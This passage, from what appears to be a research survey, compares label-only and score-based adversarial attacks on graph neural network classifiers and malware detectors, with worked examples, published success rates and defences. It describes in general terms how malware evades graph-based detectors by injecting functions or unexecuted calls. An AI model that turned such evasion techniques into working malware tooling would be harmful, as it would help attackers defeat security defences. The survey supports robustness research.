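2. Link the new node to the target and to a random selection of those neighbours. The new node may have no more links than the dataset's average.
3. Copy the target's features to the new node, then flip K of them at random. A flip turns 0 into 1 or 1 into 0. If a feature is continuous, it jumps to the dataset's minimum or maximum, whichever is further away.
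4. Query the classifier and compute the loss. Each node near the injection contributes the score of its correct class minus the highest score among the wrong classes. This contribution cannot go below −0.05, so the attacker gains nothing by pushing a misclassified node further over the boundary.
5. Replace some of the K flips with new ones and query again. If the loss falls, keep the new set; otherwise, return to the old one.
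6. Repeat step 5 until the target and its test neighbours are all misclassified or the iterations run out.

The attacker replaces many flips at first and fewer later, because the share to replace at iteration t is A × Bᵗ, where A and B are constants and B is below 1. It chooses flips by weighting each feature according to earlier results. Every weight starts at 1 and increases by roughly q/v, where v is the number of iterations that involved the feature and q is the number of times the feature was credited. A feature credited in three of four iterations gains about 0.75. The formula adds 0.001 to both q and v, so an untried feature gains exactly 1, which makes the attacker more likely to try it. The attacker draws features with probabilities proportional to their weights, which are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution that describes uncertainty about a set of probabilities.

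Two conditions in the published algorithm look like misprints. One credits a newly flipped feature when the loss does not fall, which would favour unhelpful features. The other continues the search while some node is misclassified, so the search would never start on a neighbourhood that the classifier labels correctly.

An example shows why the search needs scores. Suppose the target has six binary features (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) and K is 2. With an exact copy of the target attached, the target's correct class leads by 0.40. Flipping each of the copy's features changes this lead by −0.10, −0.10, −0.20, −0.25, +0.05 and −0.05 respectively.

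| Iteration | Features flipped | Lead of the correct class | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 and 5 | 0.35 | Unchanged |
| 1 | 1 and 3 | 0.10 | Unchanged |
| 2 | 3 and 4 | −0.05 | Changed |

The attacker keeps feature 3 after the first iteration because the lead has shrunk. A label-only attacker would see no difference between the first two rows. Only one of the 15 possible pairs changes the label, so testing pairs in random order would take eight queries on average. Cora has 1,433 features, which form just over a million pairs.

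When the new nodes equalled 5% of the graph, QUGIA reduced the reported accuracy, averaged over three undefended GNNs, to 0.815 on Cora and 0.778 on arXiv, a larger citation network. G2A2C, with the same maximum number of queries per node, reduced it to 0.953 and 0.903. Liu and colleagues call these figures test accuracy, but they are probably shares of the accuracy before the attack. On Citeseer, for example, the figure after one attack was 0.998, although the GCN in Ju and colleagues' experiments classified only 70.3% of that dataset correctly before any attack. If so, QUGIA removed 18.5% of the original accuracy on Cora.

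Liu and colleagues say the gap is partly because G2A2C focuses on one target at a time, while a QUGIA node can affect several. The main paper gives no value for the iteration limit, so the number of queries used to get these results is unknown.

### From one node's label to a whole graph's

An attack on a node classifier has to change one node's vector, and the attacker can link the new node directly to that node. The average paper in Cora has four links. If a new node attaches to such a paper, a GCN gives the new node's message a weight of 1/√(6 × 2), or about 0.29, in the paper's updated vector, compared with 1/6, or about 0.17, for the paper's own previous vector. In a 30-node graph with mean pooling, the new node and the neighbour it alters each have a weight of only 1/31 in the pooled vector. Success with one node and one edge on Cora is therefore weak evidence of how many nodes a graph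 attack would need.

Attackers have one advantage against a graph classifier, because it pools the new node's own vector with the others, whereas in an attack on a node classifier the new node affects the prediction only through its influence on the target node.

A label-only attacker also learns less from each query to a graph classifier, which returns a single class for the whole graph. A node classifier can return scores for the target and all its neighbours at once, which QUGIA uses, and one new node can change the labels of several of these nodes.

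Reusing what the attacker has learned is also harder in graph classification, because every target is a new graph. *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks* criticises case-by-case optimisation because "no knowledge can be saved and reused", and a trained policy is meant to solve this. But TEANI's training procedure takes the set of target nodes as input, so its results don't show that the policy works on new targets even within the same graph. Dai and colleagues trained an edge-changing policy across many graphs, which suggests that a policy for features might also transfer, at least among graphs with the same kinds of features, such as the compounds in NCI1, which all draw on the same 37 atom types.

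### What a label-only attacker could reuse

The feature search is much smaller in the graph datasets than in Cora. An average NCI1 compound has 30 atoms, and there are 37 atom types, so an attacker can add one atom with one bond in 30 × 37 = 1,110 ways. Trying them all would take fewer queries than Mu and colleagues' edge-flipping attack used on an average NCI1 graph, although many of the results would violate valence rules. Two new atoms give more than 600,000 combinations, too many to test. In COIL-DEL, QUGIA's rule of using only extreme values leaves four choices for a node's pair of coordinates, so there are 88 ways to add one node with one link to a 22-node graph. In IMDB-BINARY, the attacker has no choice of features.

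For larger injections, several ideas from the node attacks could work with labels alone. None of the papers on these attacks tests the ideas on whole graphs, so their value there is only inferred.

QUGIA starts from an inconspicuous node and searches for a successful one. Liu and colleagues contrast this with an earlier attack on text-like data, which finds a success first and then makes it less noticeable. QUGIA's search could also run in that order, which suits a label-only attacker. Once some injection has changed the label, the attacker can restore features or remove links one at a time and keep each change that leaves the label wrong. This makes the attack less conspicuous but doesn't help to find the first success.

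TIRBA's guidance could help with that. It uses scores to identify the second most likely class, but a two-class task such as NCI1 has only one other class, so the attacker would not need scores for this step. The attacker could query a collection of compounds, note which atom types are more common among those given the other label, and try these types first. The attacker could reuse the results for every target, so the average number of queries per target would fall as the number of targets grew. However, the more common atom types may not be the ones that cause the label, and a GIN may respond more to how atoms connect than to how many there are.

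The attacker could also extend Zhou and colleagues' search over links to include features. For three new atoms in a 30-atom compound, this would add 111 weights for atom types to the 90 for links, and each new atom would take the type with the highest weight. Comparing two directions would still take one query and need only its label. But a small change to the weights would often leave every atom's type the same, and the attacker would then learn nothing about the features from the query. Using larger steps for the feature weights, or searching over atom types and links in separate rounds, might avoid this.

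## Malware detectors that classify call graphs

An altered call graph is useful to a malware writer only if it comes from a program that still runs and still does what the original did. This requirement is stricter than the one for molecular graphs, where an attack can count as a success even if the altered compound could not exist.

Malware detectors represent programs mainly as call graphs or control-flow graphs. In a call graph, each node is a function and each edge is a call from one function to another. In a control-flow graph, each node is a block of instructions that run one after another, and the edges show which block can run next. *A Survey on Malware Detection with Graph Representation Learning* (Bilot, El Madhoun and colleagues, 2023) describes how detectors then commonly assign one label to the whole graph.

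The attacker must keep the program working. Because the program may depend on any existing function or call, the attacker is mostly limited to adding new ones. Keeping the program working also ensures that its true label doesn't change.

### Added calls and labels only: BagAmmo

BagAmmo, the attack in *Black-box Adversarial Example Attack towards FCG Based Android Malware Detection* (2023), adds calls between functions that an Android app already contains. The app never executes these calls, but they appear as edges in its call graph. The attack is label-only because the attacker sees only "benign" or "malicious" for each query, but it isn't node injection because it adds only edges.

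The paper gives two reasons for not adding functions. Code analysis easily finds functions that nothing calls, and many detectors use only the edges of the graph. The first reason does not apply to new functions that the program calls.

The attacker knows that the detector uses a call graph but not how detailed the graph is. Some detectors merge functions into classes, packages or larger groups called families. One of the targets, MaMaDroid, distinguishes 340 packages but only 11 families, so a search at the wrong level wastes queries on differences that the detector ignores.

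BagAmmo uses an evolutionary search in which each candidate is a set of added calls. It starts from random sets, keeps the best ones, exchanges calls between them and makes small random changes. It maintains a separate population for each possible level of detail and copies good candidates between populations. In one test on MaMaDroid, the population with the correct level gradually became dominant.

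The search ranks candidates first by how likely the detector is to classify them as benign, then by how few calls they add. Labels alone cannot rank the candidates that fail, so BagAmmo trains a small GCN as a substitute model on the graphs it has queried and their labels. The substitute gives each candidate a graded score, and the search relies on it more in later rounds. Neither Mu and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues use their labels this way.

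The attack was tested on 32 detectors with 100 malicious apps each. It succeeded on every app for 30 of the detectors and on 99 apps for the other two, averaging 99.9%. The added calls equaled 1% to 21% of the existing edges. Only two of the detectors were graph neural networks (GNNs), so the result is weak evidence of how well the attack works on GNNs in particular. The others turned the graph into a list of numbers and passed it to a conventional classifier, such as a random forest, or to an ordinary neural network.

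The number of queries is less certain. According to a footnote, the attack needs only dozens, or several hundred if the attacker also wants to reduce the number of added calls. The main results instead count rounds of interaction, which average between 7 and 19 per target. If a round tests ten candidates in each of three populations and every candidate takes a query, 15 rounds come to 450 queries. It is also unclear how many queries the substitute replaces. The attack needed fewer queries with the substitute in almost all the tests, but in the rounds that use it, the published algorithm still queries the real detector to label new training examples.

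Attacks that almost always succeed against some detectors may succeed less often against others. In *FCGHunter*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested a later call-graph attack in 40 settings on Android and reported an average success rate of 87.9%, at least 40.9% better than the earlier attacks they compared it with. Against one robust detector, the earlier attacks either succeeded less than 24% of the time or could not run at all.

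### Added functions and confidence scores: PhantomCall

*PhantomCall* (2026) describes a node injection attack on Windows malware detectors. The attack adds functions to a program and calls to them. The program runs these functions, but they do not change its behaviour. The attack is score-based because the attacker sees the malware probability that the detector assigns to each version of the program.

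The search picks a random place in the program, adds functions there and queries the detector. It tries several versions of the functions' contents, keeps the one that lowers the detector's score most, then moves on to another place. Two other variants of the search sometimes accept a worse score to escape a dead end, but the greedy search had the highest success rate in most settings. Against two of the three detectors, MalConv and MalGraph, the search tries at most 20 places with 20 versions at each, or about 400 queries per program. Against the third, SAFE+GNN, the greedy search tries up to 45 places but only one version at each.

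The table gives the results of the greedy version. A detector flags a program when the program's score exceeds a threshold, which the operator sets by choosing the share of harmless programs the detector may wrongly flag. Allowing 0.1% false alarms instead of 1% requires a higher threshold, which usually makes evasion easier.

| Detector | What it reads | Pooling over functions | Functions added per place | Success at 0.1% false alarms | Success at 1% |
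|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | Raw bytes | None | 1–3 | 100% | 98.3% |
| MalGraph | Control-flow and call graphs | Maximum | 1–3 | 96.8% | 96.9% |
| SAFE+GNN | Call graph | Mean | 2,500–3,500 | 97.4% | 85.0% |

MalConv does not use a graph, so only the other two rows concern graph classifiers. The attack also succeeded on programs far from the decision boundary. Among programs that MalGraph had rated at least 99.9% likely to be malware, it succeeded on 81% at the setting that was stricter for the attacker.

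*PhantomCall* also reports a second experiment, in which the attack adds no function nodes and makes only its usual small changes to the control-flow graph. At a 1% false-alarm rate, success against MalGraph fell from 94.3% to 84.1% (for one of the non-greedy searches), and success against SAFE+GNN fell from 85.0% to 0.1%. Almost all of the attack's success against SAFE+GNN therefore depends on adding nodes, but most of its success against MalGraph does not.

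*Semantics-Preserving Node Injection Attacks Against GNN-based ACFG Malware Classifiers* (Zapzalka, Salem and Mohaisen) describes attacks that also keep the program working while adding nodes, in this case to control-flow graphs. The attacks exploit how GNNs combine information from many nodes, but the attacker has partial knowledge of the detector.

### Three functions or three thousand

Adding one to three functions per place was enough to evade MalGraph, and most successful attacks changed only one place. Against SAFE+GNN, adding the same number succeeded on 3.8% of programs, while adding 2,500 to 3,500 per place succeeded on 84.2% in the same test. The median successful attack on SAFE+GNN changed two places at the easier threshold (roughly 6,000 new functions) and four at the harder one (roughly 12,000).

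The way the detectors pool function vectors would explain this. In a program with 1,000 functions, three new ones have a combined weight of 0.3% in the mean, while 3,000 have a weight of 75%. Under maximum pooling, one new function can be enough to change the result. Measurements of the detectors' internal vectors fit this explanation. After the attack, the average length of the vector for a whole program fell from 4.4 to 0.4 in SAFE+GNN, as if the new functions had diluted the old ones, but rose from 81 to 191 in MalGraph.

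However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of pooling. MalGraph also uses the control-flow graph, and its training set was more than ten times as large. SAFE+GNN represents functions differently and was trained specially for the experiment. A cleaner test would be to train the same network twice, once with each kind of pooling, and attack both versions.

Mean pooling also protects a detector only if something limits the number of new nodes. Zhou and colleagues allowed new nodes equal to 10% or 15% of the original ones. PhantomCall limits only file growth, to 5% for the first two detectors and 30% for SAFE+GNN. Even a small limit on file growth can allow very many new nodes, because the added functions are tiny. Thousands of them increased the median file by only 5% at the easier threshold and 16.5% at the harder one.

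### The same attack with and without scores

BagAmmo had higher success rates with less information, but the two attacks differ in platform, target detectors and allowed changes, so this does not show that scores are useless. BagAmmo does show that labels can be enough to evade some call-graph detectors almost every time. Neither attack shows how often a label-only attacker could succeed by adding functions.

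Ling, Wu and colleagues (2024) provide a better comparison in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*. They ran the same attack on the same Windows detectors, first with scores and then with labels only. Their attack, MalGuise, changes the nodes and edges of the control-flow graph but adds no functions. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries sequences of changes and spends more effort on the promising ones. The search judges a sequence by whether it lowers the probability of malware when scores are available, and only by the detector's final verdict when they are not.

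They also tested SRL, an earlier attack that uses reinforcement learning to choose changes to the control-flow graph. The table gives success rates on 10,000 malicious programs.

| Attack | Detector | False alarms allowed | With scores | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalGuise | MalGraph | 1% | 97.5% | 96.8% |
| MalGuise | MalGraph | 0.1% | 97.8% | 96.5% |
| MalGuise | Magic | 1% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
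| MalGuise | Magic | 0.1% | 99.4% | 99.1% |
| SRL | MalGraph | 1% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| SRL | MalGraph | 0.1% | 19.6% | 15.3% |
| SRL | Magic | 1% | 25.4% | 3.8% |
| SRL | Magic | 0.1% | 86.8% | 47.5% |

MalGuise succeeded almost as often without scores, while SRL's success rate fell by 39 percentage points against Magic at the easier threshold and by more than half at the harder one. This is probably because MalGuise's task was easy. Changing a single block was enough for 61% of the programs that evaded Magic, and success with scores stayed above 97% on all the detectors when the attacker could make only two changes. Scores add little when a few unguided attempts usually work. SRL succeeds less often, so information about which failed attempts came close can help it more.

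SRL also did worse with only labels than with scores in the BagAmmo experiments, where it added calls to Android apps. But BagAmmo, using only labels, beat SRL with scores by four percentage points when the added calls equalled 20% of the existing edges. A good search can therefore make up for poorer feedback, at least when compared with a weak search.

PhantomCall has no label-only version. The closest test replaces its search with a single random choice of contents at each place. At a 1% false alarm rate, this reduced success against MalGraph from 94.3% to 41.8%. This drop overstates the value of scores, because the random version also makes only about 20 attempts instead of 400. An attacker with only labels could make 400 random attempts and stop at the first success. This baseline is missing for both PhantomCall and Zhou and colleagues' attack.

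### Whether the altered programs still work

An altered graph may not match any possible program. SRL produces altered graphs but no programs, so its success rates may include graphs for which no program can be built. The other three attacks produce runnable files.

Ling and colleagues ran original and altered programs in an isolated environment and compared their sequences of requests to the operating system. Malware can behave differently from one run to the next, so they also ran each original twice. An altered program passed if it differed from its original by less than a threshold, which they set so that 99.5% of the repeated runs would pass. Between 91% and 94% of the successful MalGuise files passed. In the PhantomCall experiments, which used the same method, 86% to 97% passed, depending on the detector.

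Multiplying the success rate by the pass rate gives the share of cases in which the attack produces working, undetected malware, which is a better measure of the threat. Against SAFE+GNN, an 85.0% success rate and a 97.0% pass rate give about 82%. The share is between 86% and 91% for PhantomCall's other settings. These are estimates because the tests covered only samples of the successful files and left out programs that made very few requests.

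The test is also fairly lenient. It applies one threshold to every program, so the most erratic programs determine how much a stable one may change. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot prove two programs equivalent in every environment. The evidence that BagAmmo preserves behavior is a check of 50 apps, which all ran as before and never executed the added calls.

### Defences tested on these detectors

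Adversarial training, which adds altered programs to the training data, weakened the attacks but did not stop them. After Ling and colleagues retrained three detectors from scratch with MalGuise files, the attack still succeeded on 55% of programs against MalGraph, 83% against Magic and 51% against MalConv.

The PhantomCall experiments used a lighter version, fine-tuning each existing detector on 300 altered and 300 harmless programs.

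| Detector | Success before fine-tuning | Success after | Change in the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 99.9% | 81.0% | 2–3 times as many places changed |
| MalGraph | 97.1% | 82.7% | 2–3 times as many places changed |
| SAFE+GNN | 85.0% | 26.3% | No more places changed |

SAFE+GNN's fine-tuning examples came from the same collection as its original training data. The original data for the other two detectors was unavailable, and stronger fine-tuning on different data made their training unstable. The large drop for SAFE+GNN therefore does not show that mean pooling makes a detector easier to defend.

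BagAmmo's test of retraining is less informative. Retraining became effective once the training data included more than 40 of 100 altered apps. But the test used only the remaining apps, so it doesn't show how well the retrained detector would hold up if an attacker ran the search again against it.

Rules that look for traces of the attack raise more false alarms than the detectors, which were set to flag at most 1% of harmless programs. One rule caught every PhantomCall file but also flagged 9.5% of 6,867 harmless programs. Flagging every program that broke any of three rules also caught every PhantomCall file, with a false alarm rate of 17.4%.

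Another rule caught 99.9% of the files, with 0.1% false alarms, by detecting that the new functions never called anything. When the attacker added calls among the new functions, the rule caught only 10.5%. The paper presents this as a simple way round the rule, but it also reduced the attack's success rate against SAFE+GNN from 85.0% to 50.7% at 1% false alarms. A rule that an attacker can evade may still be useful if evading it makes the attack less effective.

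All these defences depended on knowing the attack in advance. *MaskDroid Robust Android Malware Detection with Masked Graph Representations* argues that, for this reason, existing defences often fail against unfamiliar attacks, and it proposes building robustness into the detector itself.

PhantomCall files made to fool MalConv and MalGraph got past three commercial antivirus products only 14% to 18% of the time, probably because those products also use evidence that the attack leaves unchanged, such as text strings and known signatures. The attacker did not query these products during the search, so an attack aimed at them directly might do better.

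## What confidence values and internal embeddings add

Confidence values help an attacker most when very few altered graphs change the label. When many do, an attacker who sees only labels can find one almost as quickly. This would explain why removing confidence values barely reduced MalGuise's effectiveness but reduced SRL's much more against the Magic detector.

### Building up and cutting back

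An attacker who sees confidence values can start from the original graph and query the classifier after each edit, keeping the edit if confidence in the correct class falls. A label stays the same until the graph crosses the decision boundary, so a label-only attacker has to work in the opposite order. The attacker first looks for an altered graph with a different label, however large the change, and then undoes as much of the change as possible while the label stays wrong.

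Label-only attacks on images follow the same order. In *MLA-CoE*, Chen, Diao and colleagues (2026) attack classifiers that can give one image several labels, trying to remove one label without changing the others. The attacker uses an object detector to find the object behind the unwanted label and blurs that part of the image. If this produces the desired labels, the attacker gradually reduces the change. Otherwise, the attack fails and the algorithm returns the original image.

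Finding a starting point can be harder when injecting nodes than when altering images. An untargeted attack on an image classifier can start from any image of another class, but an attacker who injects nodes needs a graph of another class that contains the whole original graph. There may be no injection within the budget that changes the label, in which case the attacker has no starting point to reduce.

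To illustrate the difference in queries, suppose an injected node can link to any of 12 existing nodes. Six of the links each raise the attack loss by 0.3, and the other six each lower it by 0.3. The loss starts at −1.0 when the new node has no links, and the label changes when the loss rises above zero, so the attacker needs at least four more helpful links than harmful ones.

With confidence scores, the attacker queries the starting graph, then tries the links one at a time in random order and keeps those that raise the loss. The fourth link kept changes the label, so the final graph has four new links. The attack takes eight queries on average.

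With labels alone, the attacker tries random sets of links without repeating any. Of the 4,096 possible sets, 79 change the label, so finding one takes about 51 queries on average. Successful sets most often contain five helpful links and one harmful link. The attacker then removes the links one at a time, putting back any whose removal restores the original label. This takes about six more queries and usually leaves four links.

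The table repeats the calculation for starting points closer to the boundary and further away.

| Starting loss | Sets of links that change the label | Average queries with scores | Average queries with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 794 | 5 | 11 |
| −1.0 | 79 | 8 | 57 |
| −1.7 | 1 | 12 | 2,054 |

The label-only attacker needs about twice as many queries near the decision boundary and about 170 times as many far from it, where nearly all the queries are spent looking for the first success. Removing unneeded links afterwards takes few queries in every case because a label is informative at the boundary. If removing a link restores the original label, the attacker knows the link was needed.

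The example favours scores because each link has the same effect regardless of the others. In a GNN, two links may help only when added together. An attacker who added them one at a time would see no improvement from either and discard both, while a random set might include the pair.

### How much a label can reveal

A label from a classifier with C classes gives the attacker at most log₂(C) bits of information. The limit is 1 bit for IMDB-BINARY and NCI1, which have two classes, and about 6.6 bits for COIL-DEL, which has 100.

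A search can take far more queries than this limit suggests. In the last row of the table, only one of the 4,096 sets of links works. Identifying it takes 12 bits, which would be 12 queries at 1 bit each, but the search takes about 2,048. Almost every query returns the original label, and such a predictable answer gives the attacker very little information. The first random query yields about 0.003 bits on average. In the first row, where almost a fifth of the sets work, it yields about 0.7 bits. The attacker can also use any of those 794 sets, so there is no need to identify a particular one.

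Extra classes don't necessarily help the attacker either. Mu and colleagues check only whether the label differs from the original, so their attack gets at most 1 bit from each query, even on COIL-DEL. The attack used slightly fewer queries on COIL-DEL (1,621) than on the two-class datasets (1,800 and 1,822), but the graphs also differ in size and density.

### The attacks side by side

The table covers the main attacks on whole graphs that query the victim. MalGuise is left out because its versions with and without scores can be compared directly. The success rates for RL-S2V, the genetic search and GRABNEL's edge flips are the drop in accuracy divided by the original accuracy.

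| Attack | Access | Permitted change | Budget | Queries per graph | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only edge flipping | Labels | Add or delete edges | 20% of node pairs | 1,621–1,822 on average | 82–92% |
| Label-only node injection | Labels | Add nodes and link them to old ones | New nodes equal to 10% or 15% of old ones | 544–823 in one experiment | 28–72% |
| RL-S2V | Labels | Add or delete edges | One edge | None on new graphs, but many in training | 5–59% |
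| HMIA-LLM | Labels | Add replies to a thread | 50 messages | Up to 50 | Accuracy fell from 87–93% to 49–76% |
| BagAmmo | Labels | Add calls that never run | Added calls equalled 1–21% of edges | Dozens to several hundred | 99–100% |
| Genetic search | Confidence values | Add or delete edges | One edge | Up to about 1,000 | 13–60% |
| GRABNEL, edge flips | Confidence values | Add or delete edges | 3% of n² | Up to 200–6,640 for average graphs | 10–85% |
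| GRABNEL, Twitter | Confidence values | Add accounts | New nodes equal to 5% of old ones | Reported per node | About one third |
| PhantomCall | Confidence values | Add functions | File growth of 5% or 30% | Up to 45 or 400 | 85–97% |
| PEA | Node embeddings | Add nodes with weighted links | Squared link weights, as a share of edges | 1 | Accuracy fell unevenly |

The attacks in the table can't be ranked by success rate, because the rate depends too much on the victim classifier. Wan and colleagues ran the same random search on PROTEINS against two classifiers, with the same rules for edits and queries. It succeeded on 73% of the graphs that the GCN had classified correctly, but on only 6% of those that Graph U-Net had classified correctly. That gap is larger than most of the differences between attacks in the table.

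The budgets also have no common scale, because they variously limit node pairs, new nodes or file size, and a generous budget can make a weak search look strong. The graphs range from film casts of about 20 people to programs with thousands of functions.

The query counts also don't show that attacks need more queries when they see only labels. The label-only attacks on standard graph datasets used between 544 and 1,822 queries, well within GRABNEL's allowance of 200 to 6,640 for graphs of average size. The numbers are also similar per permitted edit. GRABNEL may use 40 queries for each one, while Mu and colleagues used 21 on NCI1, 37 on COIL-DEL and 49 on IMDB-BINARY. But GRABNEL's figure is a maximum and theirs are averages, so GRABNEL could need far fewer queries than its allowance if it usually succeeds early.

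### Changing the feedback on the same victims

Attacking the same models with and without confidence values is a better way to measure how much those values help. Dai and colleagues separated the two settings in 2018, calling them PBA-C (confidence) and PBA-D (discrete labels). They generated 15,000 random graphs made of one, two or three disconnected parts and trained a GNN to count the parts. The true count is easy to compute, so they could reject any edit that changed it.

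The attack that used confidence values was a genetic algorithm, which combined and mutated the altered graphs that raised the classifier's loss most. The attack that used only labels was RL-S2V, the paper's reinforcement learning method. The table shows the classifier's accuracy (%) for the smallest and largest numbers of message-passing rounds tested.

| Nodes per graph | Rounds | Before the attack | Genetic search, with confidence | RL-S2V, with labels |
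|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–20 | 2 | 93.2 | 39.9 | 42.9 |
| 15–20 | 5 | 99.1 | 85.9 | 91.3 |
| 40–50 | 2 | 92.6 | 59.5 | 61.0 |
| 40–50 | 5 | 97.9 | 42.5 | 49.5 |
| 90–100 | 2 | 94.6 | 65.5 | 66.1 |
| 90–100 | 5 | 98.2 | 61.1 | 64.7 |

The attack with confidence values did 0.6 to 7 percentage points better in all 12 settings, including the six not shown. But the two attacks also used different search methods. The genetic algorithm could evaluate about 1,000 altered versions of each graph (ten rounds with a population of 100), whereas RL-S2V had to learn one policy that worked across all the graphs.

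For the smallest graphs, confidence values can't be the reason for the gap. In the setting Wan and colleagues describe, the attacker can edit only one edge, and a 20-node graph has only 190 pairs of nodes. An attacker who sees only labels could try every edit in 190 queries and would find a successful one if it existed. Confidence values could reduce the number of queries but not raise the best possible success rate.

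Dai and colleagues' results on node classification support this. The attacker could delete one edge within two steps of the target, which left few options to search. On four datasets, RL-S2V with labels and the genetic search with confidence values both came within 1.2 percentage points of an exhaustive search, so a better search could have gained very little. Neither method was consistently better than the other.

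Wan and colleagues' experiments allow a closer comparison of label-only and score-based attacks, although they were not designed for this purpose. Their random search needs only labels, because it tries random sets of edits until one works. GRABNEL and SequentialRandom, which is GRABNEL without its surrogate model, both need scores. All three had the same limits on edits and queries.

| Victim and dataset | Random search, labels | SequentialRandom, scores | GRABNEL, scores and model |
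|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, IMDB-M | 6% | 9% | 10% |
| GCN, PROTEINS | 73% | 86% | 85% |
| GCN, COLLAB | 16% | 38% | 56% |
| Graph U-Net, IMDB-M | 18% | 24% | 25% |
| Graph U-Net, PROTEINS | 6% | 16% | 26% |

These success rates are again calculated from accuracy. Scores helped in every case, and on COLLAB they more than doubled the success rate even without the model. COLLAB has the largest graphs of the three datasets, and Wan and colleagues found that random search succeeded there mainly on graphs already close to the decision boundary. This matches the small example, where scores helped most when few sets of edits succeeded.

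The comparison probably overstates the value of scores, because random search doesn't use the labels from failed attempts to guide later ones, whereas BagAmmo trains a substitute model on the labels it has collected. Random search succeeded more often than GRABNEL when the attacker had made only a few queries, because it used the full edit budget from the first query while GRABNEL began with single edits.

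Ling and colleagues' malware experiment is the cleanest test on whole graphs, because they changed only the feedback and kept the rest of each attack the same. Ju and colleagues ran a similar test of node injection in node classification by rewarding only changes in the label. There is no such test of node injection against a graph classifier. The recent work on images doesn't provide a comparable test either, because Chen and colleagues compare their method with two other label-only attacks.

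### What a fair comparison requires

*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) reran seven attacks against ordinary and defended GNNs in more than 453,000 experiments. The attacks target single nodes, and the attacker has the training data instead of query access, so the success rates don't carry over to graph classifiers. The paper's findings about how to test an attack apply more generally.

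They say that for a good evaluation, the experimenter should tune the victim as a real operator would, average results over several random data splits, choose varied targets, and test both defended and undefended victims. They also recommend a simple baseline.

Each of these choices affected the results. In one poisoning test against GIN, tuning the victim model changed an attack's misclassification rate by an average of about 15%. Attacks on nodes with many neighbours succeeded only 5% to 28% of the time even without a defence, and the usual way of choosing targets selects few such nodes. On networks where similar nodes tend to be linked, the simple baseline, which picks edges using node degrees and features, was the weakest of the seven attacks against undefended models. Against defended models, it was the strongest in 19 of 45 evasion settings.

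The label-only attacks also need to be tested on several splits. Mu and colleagues trained GIN on nine tenths of each dataset and attacked the remaining tenth. On IMDB-BINARY, the classifier was more accurate on the test graphs (77.0%) than on the training graphs (69.4%), the reverse of the usual pattern. Kohli and Sikdar's own GIN averaged 71.3% over ten splits of the same dataset, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points. The tenth that Mu and colleagues attacked may therefore have been unusually easy to classify, and its graphs may have been further from the decision boundary than most.

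In graph classification, varied targets would include graphs of different sizes and at different distances from the decision boundary. Mu and colleagues avoided a biased choice of targets by attacking every test graph that the classifier got right. But a single average may not reveal that a method works only on graphs near the boundary.

An experimenter could measure how much confidence values help node injection by letting the same attack choose from the same nodes and links, once with confidence values and once with only labels. The two versions could not be identical, because the label-only one would need its own way of finding a starting point. The experiment should also include the random baseline that Zhou and colleagues left out. Plotting the success rate against the number of queries would be more useful than reporting only the final rate, because random search can lead early and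 fall behind later.

### Embeddings and a single query

In Kohli and Sikdar's attack, PEA (Perturbation by Eigenvector Alignment), the attacker queries the original graph once to get its node embeddings and then calculates which links would change them most.

They derive the rule for a simplified graph convolution network, which has no nonlinear steps. With two rounds of message passing, the node embeddings are:

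Z = S²H

Here S is the adjacency matrix scaled by the nodes' degrees, and H is the feature matrix multiplied by the model's weights. The attacker adds nodes whose features are all zero, and a matrix B holds the weights of their links to the old nodes. In two rounds, a message can travel from an old node to a new one and back to an old one, which adds BBᵀH to the old nodes' embeddings.

The attacker wants to make the size of BBᵀH as large as possible, subject to a limit of Δ² on the sum of the squared link weights. The limit also bounds how much BBᵀ can stretch the embeddings in total, so the best choice is to spend the whole budget on one direction. That direction is u₁, the eigenvector of HHᵀ with the largest eigenvalue. The solution is:

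B = Δ u₁vᵀ

The vector v has length 1 and divides the budget among the new nodes. In this simplified network, any division gives the same result.

The attacker can't compute H without the model's weights, so PEA uses the observed embeddings Z instead. Kohli and Sikdar justify the substitution with an upper bound, but that bound is constant for a given graph and budget, so it doesn't show that links chosen from Z will cause a large change. Their measurements on three citation networks are better evidence, because the version using Z changed the embeddings by about as much as the version using H.

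A large change in the embeddings does not necessarily change the label. Suppose a graph has three nodes with one number each, H = (3, 4, 0), and the attacker adds one node with Δ = 1. The rule gives the new node's links weights of 0.6, 0.8 and 0. The old nodes' embeddings increase by 3, 4 and 0, which raises their pooled sum by 7. If a higher sum favours class 1, this may flip a class 0 graph to class 1, but it pushes a class 1 graph further from the boundary. The attack amplifies the strongest pattern in H, whether or not that pattern supports the correct class.

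This fits the results on graph classification. Kohli and Sikdar attacked a two-layer GIN on six datasets with up to ten new nodes. Accuracy fell, but not steadily. On MUTAG (a set of molecules) and IMDB-BINARY, a larger attack sometimes did no more damage than a smaller one. They give a similar explanation, that a larger change can add weight to the correct class. A GIN is nonlinear, so the three-node example shows only the simplest form of the problem.

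PEA suits regression better, since a large change in a predicted number usually makes it less accurate. With five new nodes, PEA raised the GIN's error on ZINC, a molecular dataset, from 0.729 to 1.751, while random links raised it to 1.610. Better information still didn't always produce a better attack. PEA caused the largest error on three of five datasets, but random links did more damage on AQSOL, a solubility dataset, where they raised the error from 1.545 to 9.681 and PEA raised it to 8.243.

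The budget is larger than it appears. Kohli and Sikdar set it as a share of each graph's edges, and they give IMDB-BINARY an average of 212.84 edges, while Mu and colleagues report 96.53. The larger number matches a count that includes every edge in both directions and one self-loop per node. When the budget is set to 5%, their formula allows squared weights totalling 9 in an average graph, which is equivalent to nine ordinary links, or about 9% of the real edges.

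Fractional weights let an attacker add more total link weight within this budget. Five new nodes and 20 old ones have 100 possible links between them. Giving each link a weight of 0.3 uses the same budget as nine ordinary links, but the weights add up to 30 instead of 9. A GIN that sums its neighbours' messages therefore receives more than three times as much total weight. Someone who opens a new account usually can't create a hundred fractional links. Kohli and Sikdar also describe a version, PEA-D, that keeps only the strongest links and gives them full weight, and they list improving it as future work.

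PEA makes its only query before it alters the graph, so the attacker never learns whether the label has changed. An attacker who saw both labels and embeddings could fit a small classifier to the pooled embeddings of many graphs, estimate which direction leads to another class, and choose links and features that move the graph's embedding in that direction.

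## Defences against injected nodes and repeated queries

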